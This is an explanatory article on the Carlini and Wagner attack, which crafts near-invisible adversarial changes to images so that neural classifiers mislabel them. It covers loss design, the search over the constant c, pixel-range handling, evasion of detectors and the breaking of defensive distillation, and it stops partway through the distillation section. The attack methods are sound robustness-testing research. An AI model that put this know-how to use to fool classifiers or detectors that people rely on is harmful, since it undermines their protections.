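# The Carlini and Wagner attack: high-confidence adversarial examples, detectors, and a standard baseline

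## What was the attack built to test?

The Carlini and Wagner (CW) attack finds very small changes to an image that make a neural network misclassify it. Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner, computer scientists at the University of California, Berkeley, published it in 2016 in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*. At the time, researchers judged each proposed defense against such images by running the known attacks against it. Carlini and Wagner argued that those attacks were too weak for this job and offered their own as a better baseline. Their test case was defensive distillation, a way of retraining a network that had cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%. The question was whether the retrained networks had really become hard to fool or the existing attacks had just stopped working on them.

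### From pixels to a label

An image classifier is a function that takes a list of numbers and returns a probability for each class. For MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, the input is 28 × 28 = 784 brightness values between 0 and 1, and the output is a probability for each digit from 0 to 9. Colour images need three numbers per pixel. Inception v3, the largest network that Carlini and Wagner attacked, takes 268,203 numbers and chooses among 1,000 classes.

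The network doesn't produce probabilities directly. Its last layer but one gives every class a raw score, called a logit, which can be any number, positive or negative. A function called the softmax then turns the logits $Z$ into probabilities $F$:

$$F(x)_i = \frac{e^{Z(x)_i}}{\sum_j e^{Z(x)_j}}$$

Suppose the logits for cat, dog and fox are 5, 2 and 1. The softmax gives 93.6%, 4.7% and 1.7%, and the label is "cat", the class with the highest score. If the cat logit rises to 10, the probability of "cat" rises only to 99.95%, because it can't exceed 100%. The logits can therefore keep changing after the probabilities have almost stopped, so an attack that follows the slope of the logits may behave very differently from one that follows the slope of the probabilities.

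### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly so that a model misclassifies it. The name comes from Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They added a faint pattern to photographs that AlexNet, an image classifier, had labelled correctly. AlexNet then labelled the altered photographs "ostrich", although they looked the same to a human eye. The average change across 64 examples was about 0.0065 on a scale from 0 to 1, less than two of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary digital image.

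The ostrich attack was targeted, meaning the attacker chose the wrong answer in advance. In an untargeted attack, any wrong answer will do. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) gives an untargeted example in which a picture of a whale is classified as a "turtle" after a change too faint to notice. Untargeted attacks are easier, and Carlini and Wagner describe them as a quicker, often less accurate substitute for attacking every wrong class in turn and keeping the closest result. Some targets are also harder to reach than others, so Carlini and Wagner reported results for a random target, the easiest target and the hardest.

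Whether a small change to an image fools these networks depends largely on the direction of the change. Szegedy and colleagues added random noise to MNIST digits until a person could hardly read them, and the classifier still got 51% right. Adversarial changes about a sixteenth as strong reduced its accuracy to zero.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) explained adversarial examples using only arithmetic in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. Suppose a unit multiplies each of 784 pixels by a weight of magnitude 0.1 and adds up the results. If every pixel shifts by 0.1, up where its weight is positive and down where it is negative, each shift adds 0.01 to the sum, for a total of 7.84. Random shifts up and down would mostly cancel, changing the sum by only about 0.3. Real networks are not single sums, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they behave linearly enough for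 the same method to work.

### Measuring a small change

"Small" needs a definition, and attackers have used three. All belong to a family called $L_p$ distances. Take an image of four pixels and two possible changes to it:

| Change to the four pixels | $L_0$: how many pixels changed | $L_2$: straight-line distance | $L_\infty$: largest single change |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.3, 0, −0.4, 0) | 2 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
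| (0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2) | 4 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

$L_2$ is the Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The first change is smaller under $L_0$, and the second is smaller under the other two distances. An attack that looks excellent under one distance can therefore look poor under another, and a defence tested under one may offer no protection under another.

Carlini and Wagner acknowledge that none of the three distance metrics matches what people notice in a picture. They built a version of their attack for each metric, and researchers usually mean the $L_2$ version when they say "the CW attack". The size of the change is usually called distortion.

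### The attacks in use by 2016

Five methods were in circulation when Carlini and Wagner started work.

The **L-BFGS** attack, introduced by Szegedy and colleagues, tries to minimise both the size of the change to the input and the network's loss for the target label. A constant sets the balance between the two aims, and the attack repeats the search with different constants to find the smallest change that works. It is named after the off-the-shelf optimiser it uses.

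The **fast gradient sign** method of Goodfellow and colleagues computes once how the network's loss responds to each pixel, then moves every pixel by the same amount $\epsilon$ in the direction that raises the loss: $x' = x + \epsilon \cdot \text{sign}(\nabla_x J)$. With $\epsilon$ at 0.25 on MNIST, this single step caused one simple classifier to err 99.9% of the time. Goodfellow and colleagues wanted a method fast enough to use during training, and its success also supported their linear explanation.

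**Iterative gradient sign.** In *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) apply the same step repeatedly. They change each pixel by one brightness level at a time and clip the result to keep every pixel within $\epsilon$ of its original value. On 50,000 ImageNet photographs, the single-step method roughly halved Inception v3's accuracy at the smallest $\epsilon$, but larger values barely reduced it further until $\epsilon$ reached 32 levels. The iterative method made finer changes and caused more errors at small and moderate $\epsilon$.

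The **Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA)** changes as few pixels as possible. The attack, introduced by Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues in *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (2015), rates pairs of pixels by how much changing them would raise the target class's score and lower the others, changes the best pair, and repeats. On MNIST, it reached the chosen target 97% of the time while altering an average of 4.02% of the pixels, or about 32 of 784.

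DeepFool, by Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, treats the boundaries between classes as flat, so it can calculate the shortest step across the nearest one exactly. Because the boundaries are actually curved, the method takes that step, recalculates from the new position, and repeats until the label changes, usually in fewer than three rounds.

Fast gradient sign was the one built for speed, and its iterative form gives up some of that speed for finer changes. L-BFGS and DeepFool go after the smallest $L_2$ change, JSMA after the fewest pixels. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues measured what the differences cost. Their figures divide the $L_2$ size of the change by the $L_2$ size of the image itself, so lower is better for the attacker:

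| Network and images | DeepFool | Fast gradient sign | L-BFGS |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST digits | 0.20 in 110 ms | 1.0 in 20 ms | 0.25 in over 4 s |
| Network in Network, CIFAR-10 photographs | 0.023 in 1,100 ms | 0.12 in 180 ms | 0.024 in over 50 s |
| GoogLeNet, ImageNet photographs | 0.0019 in 800 ms | 0.047 in 80 ms | no figure |

On MNIST, the fast method needed a change as large as the image, measured in $L_2$, to fool the network on 90% of digits. That measure puts the fast method at a slight disadvantage because it works in $L_\infty$. But when Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues switched to $L_\infty$ on the MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, DeepFool's changes were still about a third to a half the size of the fast method's.

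### Why a failed attack proves little

A network's robustness at an image is the distance from that image to its nearest adversarial example. Usually nobody can calculate this distance exactly, but an attack gives an upper bound. If an attack finds an adversarial example at distance 2.0, the robustness is 2.0 or less. A better attack might find one at 1.2, and there might be another at 0.9 that no one has found. A lower bound requires a proof that no adversarial example exists within some distance, and Carlini and Wagner noted that every attempt at such a proof until then had relied on approximations.

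The same holds when researchers fix a maximum distance and count errors within it. If the attack fails on 90% of images, accuracy under attack is *at most* 90%.

An attack can therefore fail because the model is robust or because the attack is weak, and the failure alone doesn't show which. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues encountered this problem when they gave a network extra training on fast gradient sign examples, then measured its robustness with both DeepFool and the fast gradient sign method. DeepFool showed that the network had become less robust after the first round of extra training. The fast gradient sign method missed this decline and exaggerated the effect of the training as a whole, so a researcher using only that method would have thought the defence was helping when, at that stage, it had made the network less robust.

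Carlini and Wagner responded in 2016 by building an attack strong enough that its failure would be some evidence of a defence's robustness. Its results would still give only an upper bound on that robustness. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, a guide to testing defences, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) warn that even the best existing attacks may fail against a new defence for reasons unrelated to robustness, because their designers tuned them on older defences. They add that the fast gradient sign attack was never meant as a strong test.

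*Indicators of Attack Failure* (2021) counts 13 defences, all published after the guide, whose designers had still overestimated their robustness. In *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022) introduced a way to test the attack itself. They keep nearly all of the defended network but replace its final layer with a new one, trained to tell points close to an image from points at the edge of the permitted distance. This ensures that there are adversarial examples within that distance. They then run the defence's original attack on the modified network. If the attack finds none of these examples, it is too weak for its earlier failure to be evidence of robustness. Of 13 published evaluations, 11 failed this check. Other researchers had already broken nine of those 11 defences, and Zimmermann and colleagues broke the remaining two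 with stronger attacks. Their sample leans towards defences already known to be broken, so 11 in 13 is not an estimate for the whole field, but it does show that weak attacks had repeatedly got through peer review.

### What a detector adds

Early defences mostly tried to make the network label adversarial images correctly. When those defences worked poorly, researchers turned to detectors, which are tests added to a classifier that try to flag and reject adversarial images. The attacker then needs an image that gets the wrong label and also passes the detector.

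A detector's true positive rate is the share of adversarial images it flags, and its false positive rate is the share of natural images it flags by mistake. When nearly all the images are natural, even a low false positive rate can produce more false alarms than correct flags. For example, if a system receives 100,000 images, of which 100 are adversarial, a detector with a 95% true positive rate and a 1% false positive rate catches 95 of the adversarial images. It also flags 999 natural images, so fewer than one flag in eleven is correct.

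Real detectors have done much worse than that. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) retrained one published detector as well as they could and got a true positive rate of 81% at a false positive rate of 28%. On the same 100,000 images, it would reject nearly 28,000 natural ones. Accuracy is a misleading measure here because a detector that never flags anything would be 99.9% accurate. Carlini and Wagner ask researchers to report at least the true positive rate at a 1% false positive rate, and preferably the whole ROC curve, which plots one rate against the other as the detector's threshold changes.

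The rates also depend on who is attacking. Carlini and Wagner use three kinds of attacker, adapted from earlier work by Battista Biggio and colleagues:

- A **zero-knowledge** attacker has the classifier but does not know that a detector exists.
- A **limited-knowledge** attacker knows the type of detector and how the defender trained it, but has neither its parameters nor the exact training data. This attacker can train a copy on other data, attack the copy, and hope that the results carry over.
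- A **perfect-knowledge** attacker knows everything, parameters included, and can search directly for images that fool the classifier and the detector together.

A defence has failed if the zero-knowledge attacker gets past it, and the other two tests then add little. If the perfect-knowledge attacker can't get past it, an attacker who knows less won't either. The limited-knowledge test is therefore worth running only when the perfect-knowledge attacker succeeds and the zero-knowledge attacker doesn't.

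Security researchers normally assume that the attacker knows how a defence works, which cryptographers call Kerckhoffs' principle. An attack designed against the particular defence under test is called adaptive. Carlini and colleagues see no justification for studying zero-knowledge attackers and call resistance to them a bare minimum. Carlini and Wagner included such an attacker in 2017 only to show that some detectors failed even against it. By 2019 they regretted not having made this explicit, and they discouraged other researchers from citing the 2017 paper to justify such a weak test.

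## How does the attack find a small change that fools a classifier?

The attack sets up a minimisation problem and solves it by gradient descent, the method that also trains neural networks. Gradient descent calculates how a slight change in each input would affect a quantity, adjusts all the inputs slightly to lower that quantity, and repeats. The L-BFGS attack of 2013 already balanced the size of the change against a loss. Carlini and Wagner started from that approach, tried several versions of each part, and kept the ones that gave the smallest changes.

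### Replacing the label with a loss

Write $x$ for the original image, $\delta$ for the change to it, and $t$ for the class the attacker wants. The $L_2$ attack starts from this problem:

$$\text{minimise } \|\delta\|_2 \quad \text{such that } C(x+\delta) = t \text{ and } x+\delta \in [0,1]^n$$

$C$ is the label that the classifier returns. The first condition requires this label to be the target, and the second keeps every pixel between 0 (black) and 1 (white).

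Gradient descent can't work with the first condition because a label doesn't change gradually. Almost any tiny change to a picture of a cat leaves the label at "cat", even if it is a step in a useful direction. The slope is therefore zero nearly everywhere and doesn't indicate which way to change the picture.

Carlini and Wagner therefore replace the label with a loss $f$, a number that is positive while the attack is failing and drops to zero or below once the classifier returns the target. They then add it to the squared distance:

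$$\text{minimise } \|\delta\|_2^2 + c \cdot f(x+\delta) \quad \text{such that } x+\delta \in [0,1]^n$$

The constant $c$ sets the weight of the loss relative to the distance. A higher $c$ allows a larger increase in distance for the same fall in the loss. For a suitable $c$, the new problem has the same solution as the original one. Optimisation researchers call this a penalty method because it replaces a strict condition with a penalty for breaking it.

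The loss that they settled on is the margin loss:

$$f(x') = \max\left(\max_{i \neq t} Z(x')_i - Z(x')_t,\ -\kappa\right)$$

To compute the loss, the attack subtracts the target's logit from the highest logit among the other classes. Suppose the logits for cat, dog and fox are 5, 2 and 1, and the target is "dog". The loss is 5 − 2 = 3. If a change to the image moves the logits to 3.5, 3.4 and 1, the loss falls to 0.1. If the logit for "dog" then rises to 3.6, the difference becomes −0.1, but with $\kappa = 0$ the loss stops at 0. Carlini and Wagner used $\kappa = 0$ in their main comparisons. Higher values make the attack continue past the point where the label changes.

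### A worked example

Reduce the problem to a single direction. The true class leads the target by 2 logits, and the lead falls by 4 for every unit of distance $d$. With $\kappa$ at zero, the attack has to minimise

$$d^2 + c \cdot \max(2 - 4d,\ 0)$$

The label changes at $d = 0.5$, where the lead reaches zero. Before that point, the slope of the objective is $2d - 4c$, which is zero at $d = 2c$. If $c$ is below 0.25, the search stops at $d = 2c$, before it reaches the boundary. If $c$ is 0.25 or more, the objective keeps falling until the boundary. Past the boundary, only $d^2$ remains, which rises with distance, so the minimum is at $d = 0.5$.

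| $c$ | Distance at the minimum | Remaining lead of the true class | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 1.2 | fails |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | fails |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 0 | reaches the boundary |
| 10 | 0.5 | 0 | reaches the boundary |

The cut-off at zero stops the change from growing past the boundary. Without it, the objective would be $d^2 + c(2 - 4d)$, whose minimum is at $d = 2c$ for every $c$. Setting $c = 1$ would then produce a change four times as large as necessary, and $c = 10$ one forty times as large. Only $c = 0.25$ would land on the boundary. In an early version of their paper, Carlini and Wagner criticised cross-entropy, the loss that networks usually minimise in training, for the same problem. The search can keep improving its cross-entropy after the label has changed, so gradient descent finds "very strong, but very distant" adversarial examples.

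The two classes are tied at $d = 0.5$, and a tie isn't a misclassification. But in practice gradient descent moves in small finite steps that overshoot the boundary slightly. The attack checks the label after each step and keeps the closest image so far that has the target label.

### The seven losses

Many functions besides the margin loss are positive before the label changes and zero or negative afterwards. Carlini and Wagner compared seven loss functions on 1,000 MNIST instances. Several are hinges, which fall to zero and then stay flat. A soft hinge has a rounded corner instead of a sharp one. They combined each loss with three ways of keeping the pixels between 0 and 1, explained below. The table gives the average distance and the success rate for randomly chosen targets.

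| Loss | tanh substitution | Clipping inside the objective | Clipping after each step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 4.35, 100% | 5.21, 100% | 4.11, 100% |
| Hinge on probabilities | 3.22, 44% | 8.99, 63% | 15.06, 74% |
| Soft hinge on probabilities | 3.47, 44% | 9.55, 63% | 15.84, 74% |
| Target's shortfall from a probability of 0.5 | 4.03, 55% | 7.49, 71% | 7.60, 71% |
| Logarithm of the probability | 3.58, 100% | 4.20, 100% | 3.47, 100% |
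| Hinge on logits | 3.47, 100% | 4.11, 100% | 3.41, 100% |
| Soft hinge on logits | 3.53, 100% | 4.14, 100% | 3.43, 100% |

These distances appear to be squared, since the square root of 3.47 is 1.86, close to the average $L_2$ distance of 1.76 that the same paper gives elsewhere for MNIST. The averages also leave out failures. The hinge on probabilities has the smallest average in the first column, 3.22, because it failed on 56% of the instances, and those were probably the harder ones.

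The hinge on logits, which is the margin loss with $\kappa$ set to zero, always succeeded, and its distances were slightly smaller than those of the other losses that always succeeded. Carlini and Wagner describe cross-entropy as the worst performer and point out that earlier work had recommended it most. In their table, however, the three losses that use plain probabilities missed between a quarter and more than half of their targets, whereas cross-entropy always succeeded but made larger changes than necessary.

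### Why probabilities make a poor guide

The hinge on probabilities and the hinge on logits are the same formula applied to two different layers of the network. Both reach zero at exactly the same images, but they differ in how steeply they fall toward zero.

Carlini and Wagner tracked the classifier's scores along a straight line from each of 1,000 test images to its adversarial example, on both MNIST and CIFAR-10. The target class's logit rose almost linearly, with a correlation above 0.9. Its probability therefore followed an S-shaped curve, flat at the start and steep near the boundary.

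Suppose only two classes matter and the target class starts 14 logits behind. Its probability is $1/(1+e^{14})$, or about 0.0000008. Narrowing the gap from 14 to 13 raises the probability by 0.0000014. Narrowing it from 1 to 0 raises the probability by 0.23, about 160,000 times as much, although the gap shrinks by the same amount.

Carlini and Wagner measured a difference of that order in real networks. For their cross-entropy loss, the average gradient was about $2^{-20}$ near the original image and $2^{-1}$ at the closest adversarial example, a ratio of roughly 500,000. No single $c$ works at both ends of that path, because a small $c$ leaves the loss too weak to move the search away from the original image, while a $c$ large enough to do so makes the loss outweigh the distance term as soon as the gradient grows, and the search then moves towards the target regardless of how far it goes.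 When they tried constants from $10^{-10}$ to $10^{10}$, the shortfall loss needed an average $c$ of $10^6$. A loss built on logits has a fairly steady slope, so one value of $c$ can work for the whole path.

The logarithm loss helps test this explanation because it also uses probabilities, yet it did almost as well as the hinge on logits. The logarithm undoes the exponential in the softmax, so when the target's probability is tiny, its logarithm nearly equals the logit gap. The important property is a steady slope, and using logits is the simplest way to get one. The theory doesn't match the table perfectly, because the published formulas for two of the losses contain errors. The logarithm loss formula takes the logarithm of a negative number, and the cross-entropy formula appears to have the wrong sign for a targeted attack.

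The attack loses this advantage if it is run on probabilities. The instructions for the released code, *nn robust attacks* (Carlini, 2016), tell users to supply their network without its softmax. The program for the $L_0$ version, *l0_attack.py* (Carlini, 2016), stops with an error if the network's outputs look like probabilities.

### Searching for c

In the worked example, every $c$ from 0.25 upwards gave the same answer. The choice of $c$ matters more for real images, because the search can move in hundreds or thousands of directions. With a very large $c$, the first steps go wherever the loss falls fastest, even if the boundary is closer in another direction, and gradient descent may never correct this. On MNIST, Carlini and Wagner found that the attack rarely worked with $c$ below 0.1. Above 1 it always worked, but the adversarial examples were further from the original images.

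Carlini and Wagner use the smallest $c$ for which the attack succeeds. This isn't always the best value, but it is usually close. In 70% of cases the resulting distance was within 5% of the best that any $c$ gave, and in 98% it was within 30%. They find this $c$ by binary search, halving the range of candidate values after each attempt based on whether the attack succeeded. To compare the seven losses, they ran 20 rounds of this search with 10,000 steps of gradient descent in each, or 200,000 steps for one image and one target, compared with one step for the fast gradient sign method.

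The released $L_2$ program, *l2_attack.py* (Carlini, 2016), has lighter default settings. It runs nine rounds, starting with $c$ at 0.001 and multiplying it by 10 after each failure until a value succeeds. It then repeatedly tries the midpoint between the largest value that failed and the smallest that succeeded. On the worked example it would try 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1, which all fail, and then 1, which succeeds. The next values would be 0.55 (success), 0.325 (success), 0.2125 (failure), 0.269 (success) and 0.241 (failure), approaching the true threshold of 0.25.

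The worked example also shows how a user could weaken the attack without noticing. Cutting the nine rounds to three to save time would keep the search from going beyond $c = 0.1$. The attack would then fail, and the network would look robust even though an adversarial example was only half a unit away.

Using a single fixed $c$ saves even more time, as the *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016) points out, but it is risky because the best value varies so much. *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses* (2018) reports that networks trained on adversarial examples often need a higher $c$ than ordinary ones. According to *Augmented Lagrangian Adversarial Attacks* (2020), the best value differs by orders of magnitude between images as well as between models. A value tuned on an undefended network could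 therefore be far too low for a defended one, where the result matters most. The 2018 and 2020 papers both propose faster attacks that don't search over $c$.

### Keeping the pixels in range

Gradient descent can push a pixel's value outside the allowed range of 0 to 1. The L-BFGS attack used an optimiser with such limits built in, but Carlini and Wagner wanted to be able to use others, so they tried three ways of keeping pixels in range.

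The simplest way to keep pixel values in the valid range is to take a step and then clip any pixel that has left it. This can work poorly with optimisers that carry momentum from one step to the next, because clipping changes the image without updating the momentum.

Another option is to leave the variables unbounded and clip only the copy that goes into the network. This doesn't interfere with the optimiser's updates, but it creates flat spots in the loss. If a pixel's variable has reached 1.3, the network receives 1.0, and a small move to 1.29 doesn't change that input. The slope of the loss for that pixel is zero, even if a darker pixel would help the attack.

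Carlini and Wagner chose the remaining option, a change of variables. They optimise over a new variable $w_i$ for each pixel and define the new pixel value as

$$x_i + \delta_i = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\tanh(w_i) + 1\right)$$

The function tanh squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1, so the pixel always ends up between 0 and 1. A $w$ of 0 gives mid-grey (0.5), a $w$ of 1 gives 0.88, and a $w$ of 3 gives 0.998. Since $w$ can take any value, any optimiser will work. However, a fully black or white pixel would need an infinite $w$, and most of an MNIST image is fully black. Carlini's program avoids this by shrinking the image's range by about one part in a million before converting it.

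The substitution doesn't seem to matter much, though it is one of the attack's best-known features. With the hinge on logits, the substitution gave an average squared distance of 3.47, against 3.41 for clipping after each step and 4.11 for clipping inside the objective. The choice of loss made a much bigger difference.

Carlini and Wagner tried three optimisers: plain gradient descent, gradient descent with momentum, and Adam, which also adjusts the step size separately for each variable. All three found equally good adversarial examples, but Adam found them much faster. They ran Adam for 10,000 steps, though in 92% of cases it came within 5% of the best result in the first 1,000.

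### Restarts and rounding

Gradient descent only goes downhill, so it can settle in a dip that isn't the lowest one. To reduce this risk, Carlini and Wagner also start from several random points around the original image, no farther from it than the closest adversarial example found so far. The early version of their paper reports that these restarts shrink the changes by 12% on average. Carlini's released program doesn't include them and starts every round from the original image, so running it with its default settings gives a slightly weaker attack than the paper describes.

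The search treats brightness as continuous, but an ordinary image file stores each value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so the result has to be rounded. Rounding hardly affects a coarse attack. The fast gradient sign method with $\epsilon = 0.1$, for example, moves each pixel by about 25 brightness levels, and rounding shifts it by at most half a level.

The CW attack can change pixel values by less than rounding does. On ImageNet, the average untargeted change had an $L_2$ size of 0.32. If spread evenly over Inception v3's 268,203 inputs, it would move each by 0.16 of a brightness level, and rounding would erase it. Carlini and Wagner therefore check the image again after rounding. If rounding has made the attack fail, they search nearby whole-number images by changing one pixel value at a time. They say this search never failed. The success rates in their paper are for the rounded images.

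### The L0 and L∞ versions

$L_0$ counts changed pixels. That count jumps from one whole number to the next, so it has no slope for gradient descent to follow. Carlini and Wagner get round this by running the $L_2$ attack again and again on fewer and fewer pixels:

1. Run the $L_2$ attack on all the pixels that are still free to change.
2. For each of them, multiply the size of its change by the gradient of the loss at that pixel. This estimates how much the pixel contributed to the attack.
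3. Reset the pixel with the smallest contribution to its original value and freeze it there.
4. Repeat until the $L_2$ attack fails, then return the last image that worked.

The gradient in step 2 matters because a pixel can change a lot and still contribute little to fooling the classifier. When Carlini and Wagner froze the pixels with the smallest changes instead, the attack altered 1.5 times as many pixels. JSMA works in the opposite direction, starting with no pixels and adding the most promising ones. They argue that removal is better because a working attack gives more information about which pixels are useless than an incomplete one gives about which will be useful. The procedure still doesn't guarantee the smallest set, since a pixel frozen early on might have been useful in another combination.

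Each round starts from the previous round's solution, which avoids most of the computation. Carlini's program reduces computation further by freezing several pixels at once, up to about six when 400 pixels are still changed. It also doubles $c$ after each failure instead of running a full binary search.

$L_\infty$, the largest change to any single pixel, causes a different problem because it has a slope only for the pixel that has changed most. Suppose one pixel has changed by 0.50 and another by 0.49. The distance term reduces the first change but has no effect on the second, which can grow to 0.51. The term then reduces the second change while the first can grow, and the search goes back and forth without making progress.

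Carlini and Wagner replace the largest change with a limit $\tau$ and charge for every pixel that exceeds it:

$$\text{minimise } c \cdot f(x+\delta) + \sum_i \max(\delta_i - \tau,\ 0)$$

The search now reduces all the large changes together. The limit, $\tau$, starts at 1. Whenever the search finds a solution with every change below $\tau$, the attack multiplies $\tau$ by 0.9 and searches again. It stops when the search can no longer stay within the limit. Reaching 0.13, a typical result for an easy target on MNIST, takes about 20 reductions, and reaching a single brightness level takes more than 50.

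### Results on undefended networks in 2016

Carlini and Wagner tested all three versions on 1,000 images each from MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, using undefended networks. They reimplemented DeepFool and the two gradient sign attacks and adapted an existing JSMA program. DeepFool can't target a chosen class, so the $L_2$ row below uses the easiest target on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and an untargeted attack on ImageNet. The other rows use random targets. Each cell gives the CW result first, and lower values are better for the attacker.

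| Distance and rival attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| $L_2$, against DeepFool | 1.36 / 2.11 | 0.17 / 0.85 | 0.32 / 0.91 |
| $L_0$ (pixels), against JSMA | 16 / 45 | 13 / 58 | 410 / never succeeded |
| $L_\infty$, against iterative gradient sign | 0.16 / 0.19 | 0.013 / 0.014 | 0.006 / 0.01 |
| $L_\infty$, against fast gradient sign | 0.16 / 0.26 | 0.013 / 0.029 | 0.006 / 0.064 |

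The CW attacks succeeded on every image. Fast gradient sign reached its random target on 42% of MNIST images, 51% of CIFAR-10 images and 2% of ImageNet images, so its averages cover only those images. JSMA couldn't run on ImageNet because comparing every pair of inputs would take about $2^{36}$ operations per step.

Carlini and Wagner reported that their $L_0$ and $L_2$ attacks found changes 2 to 10 times smaller than those of the best earlier attacks. The factor of 10 comes from the early version of the paper, where the average distance on CIFAR-10 was 0.31 for the $L_2$ attack and 3.13 for L-BFGS. In the later version, the $L_2$ attack's changes were smaller than those of DeepFool, a stronger attack than L-BFGS, by a factor of 1.6 on MNIST, 5 on CIFAR-10 and 2.8 on ImageNet. Some later tests, though, found smaller changes with DeepFool.

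The $L_\infty$ attack made much less of a difference. It beat the iterative gradient sign method by a modest margin on MNIST and hardly at all on CIFAR-10, where the simpler method was ahead on the easiest targets (an average change of 0.0078 against 0.0092). The gap was wider on ImageNet with the least likely class as the target, where the $L_\infty$ attack needed a change of 0.01 and the iterative method needed 0.03. For an untargeted attack on ImageNet, both methods and even fast gradient sign averaged 0.004, about one brightness level.

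That last figure is the basis for the paper's claim that the attack can give an ImageNet photograph any label by flipping only the lowest bit of each pixel value, which is slightly stronger than the averages support. One level is enough to produce *some* wrong label on a typical photograph, but a randomly chosen label took an average of 0.006, or one and a half levels, and the least likely label took two and a half. All of these changes are far too small to see.

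How visible the changes were depended on the distance measure and the images. On MNIST, most of the $L_2$ changes were invisible, although turning a 7 into a 6 left visible marks. The $L_0$ changes were easy to notice, as expected when only a few pixels change and each must change a lot. On CIFAR-10, Carlini and Wagner couldn't tell any of the $L_2$ or $L_\infty$ results from the originals.

Carlini and Wagner also started from a completely black image and searched, for each digit, for the smallest change that would make the MNIST network classify the image as that digit. The designers of JSMA had run the same experiment and could recognise the shapes of 0, 2, 3 and 5 in their results. With the CW attacks, none of the digits were recognisable, so the shapes in the earlier experiment weren't necessary for the network to return those labels.

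### The cost of a closer search

Finding smaller changes takes much more computation. By Carlini and Wagner's estimate, their $L_2$ and $L_\infty$ attacks were typically 10 to 100 times slower than earlier ones, and about 10 times slower than iterative gradient sign. The $L_0$ attack was 2 to 10 times slower than their optimised JSMA. They didn't publish exact times because some of the programs processed hundreds of images at once and others processed one at a time, which would have made the comparison unfair.

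*Feature Squeezing* (2017), a paper that proposed a detector, gives attack times in seconds per image, averaged over 100 images and measured on a desktop computer with one graphics card. The targeted attacks aimed at the next class in the list.

| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign | 0.002 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Iterative gradient sign | 0.01 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| DeepFool | not reported | 0.4 | 60 |
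| CW, $L_2$ | 0.3 | 10 | 21 |
| CW, $L_\infty$ | 51 | 225 | 211 |
| CW, $L_0$ | 69 | 367 | 608 |

The $L_2$ attack took 30 to 100 times as long as iterative gradient sign, a wider gap than Carlini and Wagner had estimated, but on ImageNet it was faster than DeepFool. The $L_0$ and $L_\infty$ attacks took at least 10 times as long as the $L_2$ attack, probably because only the $L_2$ program handled many images in parallel. The $L_0$ attack took 608 seconds on ImageNet, longer than the "few minutes" that Carlini and Wagner had given as the upper limit for any attack.

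An attacker who wants to fool a classifier with one image can easily wait ten minutes. But speed is a serious obstacle to training a network on adversarial examples, because the researcher has to make new ones for the whole training set over and over. Even at 10 seconds each, a single pass through the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 would take nearly six days.

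## How did it break defensive distillation?

Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues introduced defensive distillation in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* (2015). It changes how a network learns but not its layers, so the main extra work for the defender is training twice. When Carlini and Wagner studied it in 2016, none of the existing attacks worked well against it.

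### Training one network on another's probabilities

Distillation began as a way to shrink networks. Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues trained a small network to reproduce the probabilities of a large one, called the teacher, because probabilities carry more information than labels. For example, a teacher might give a badly written 7 a 60% chance of being a 7 and a 40% chance of being a 1. The small network can learn from these probabilities that the two digits look alike, which it couldn't learn from the label "7" alone.

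Defensive distillation keeps both networks the same size. It also divides every logit by a constant $T$, the temperature, before the softmax:

$$F(x)_i = \frac{e^{Z(x)_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{Z(x)_j/T}}$$

A temperature of 1 gives the ordinary softmax. At a temperature of 100, logits of 5, 2 and 1 turn into nearly equal probabilities of 34.1%, 33.1% and 32.8%. The procedure has four steps:

1. Train the teacher on the ordinary labels at a high temperature, such as 100.
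2. Run the teacher on the training images at the same temperature and record its probabilities as "soft labels".
3. Train a second network, with the same layers, on the soft labels, again at that temperature.
4. Set the temperature back to 1 and use the second network to classify new images.

Papernot and colleagues expected this to make the network less sensitive to small changes. They showed that, for fixed logits, raising $T$ shrinks the gradient of every probability. Their intuition was that the trained weights would preserve this low sensitivity after step 4, though they said this needed more analysis.

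### The reported protection

They tested the defence with JSMA, the attack that changes as few pixels as possible. For each network, they took 100 images and tried to get each one classified as each of the nine wrong classes, which makes 900 attempts. An attempt failed if it needed to change more than 112 input values. The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded.

| Training temperature | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
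|---|---|---|
| No distillation | 95.89% | 87.89% |
| 1 | 91% | 92.78% |
| 5 | 24.67% | 67% |
| 20 | 1.34% | 18.23% |
| 100 | 0.45% | 5.11% |

The drop in attack success "from 95% to 0.5%" is the MNIST result. The second figure is rounded from 0.45%, or four successful attacks in 900. Defensive distillation changed accuracy on ordinary images by less than 1.4 percentage points.

Papernot and colleagues also reported that an attacker had to change an average of 14.08% of an MNIST image's pixels (110 pixels) instead of 1.55% (12 pixels). Since the attack stopped at 112 pixels, the higher figure probably reflects that limit more than the network's robustness.

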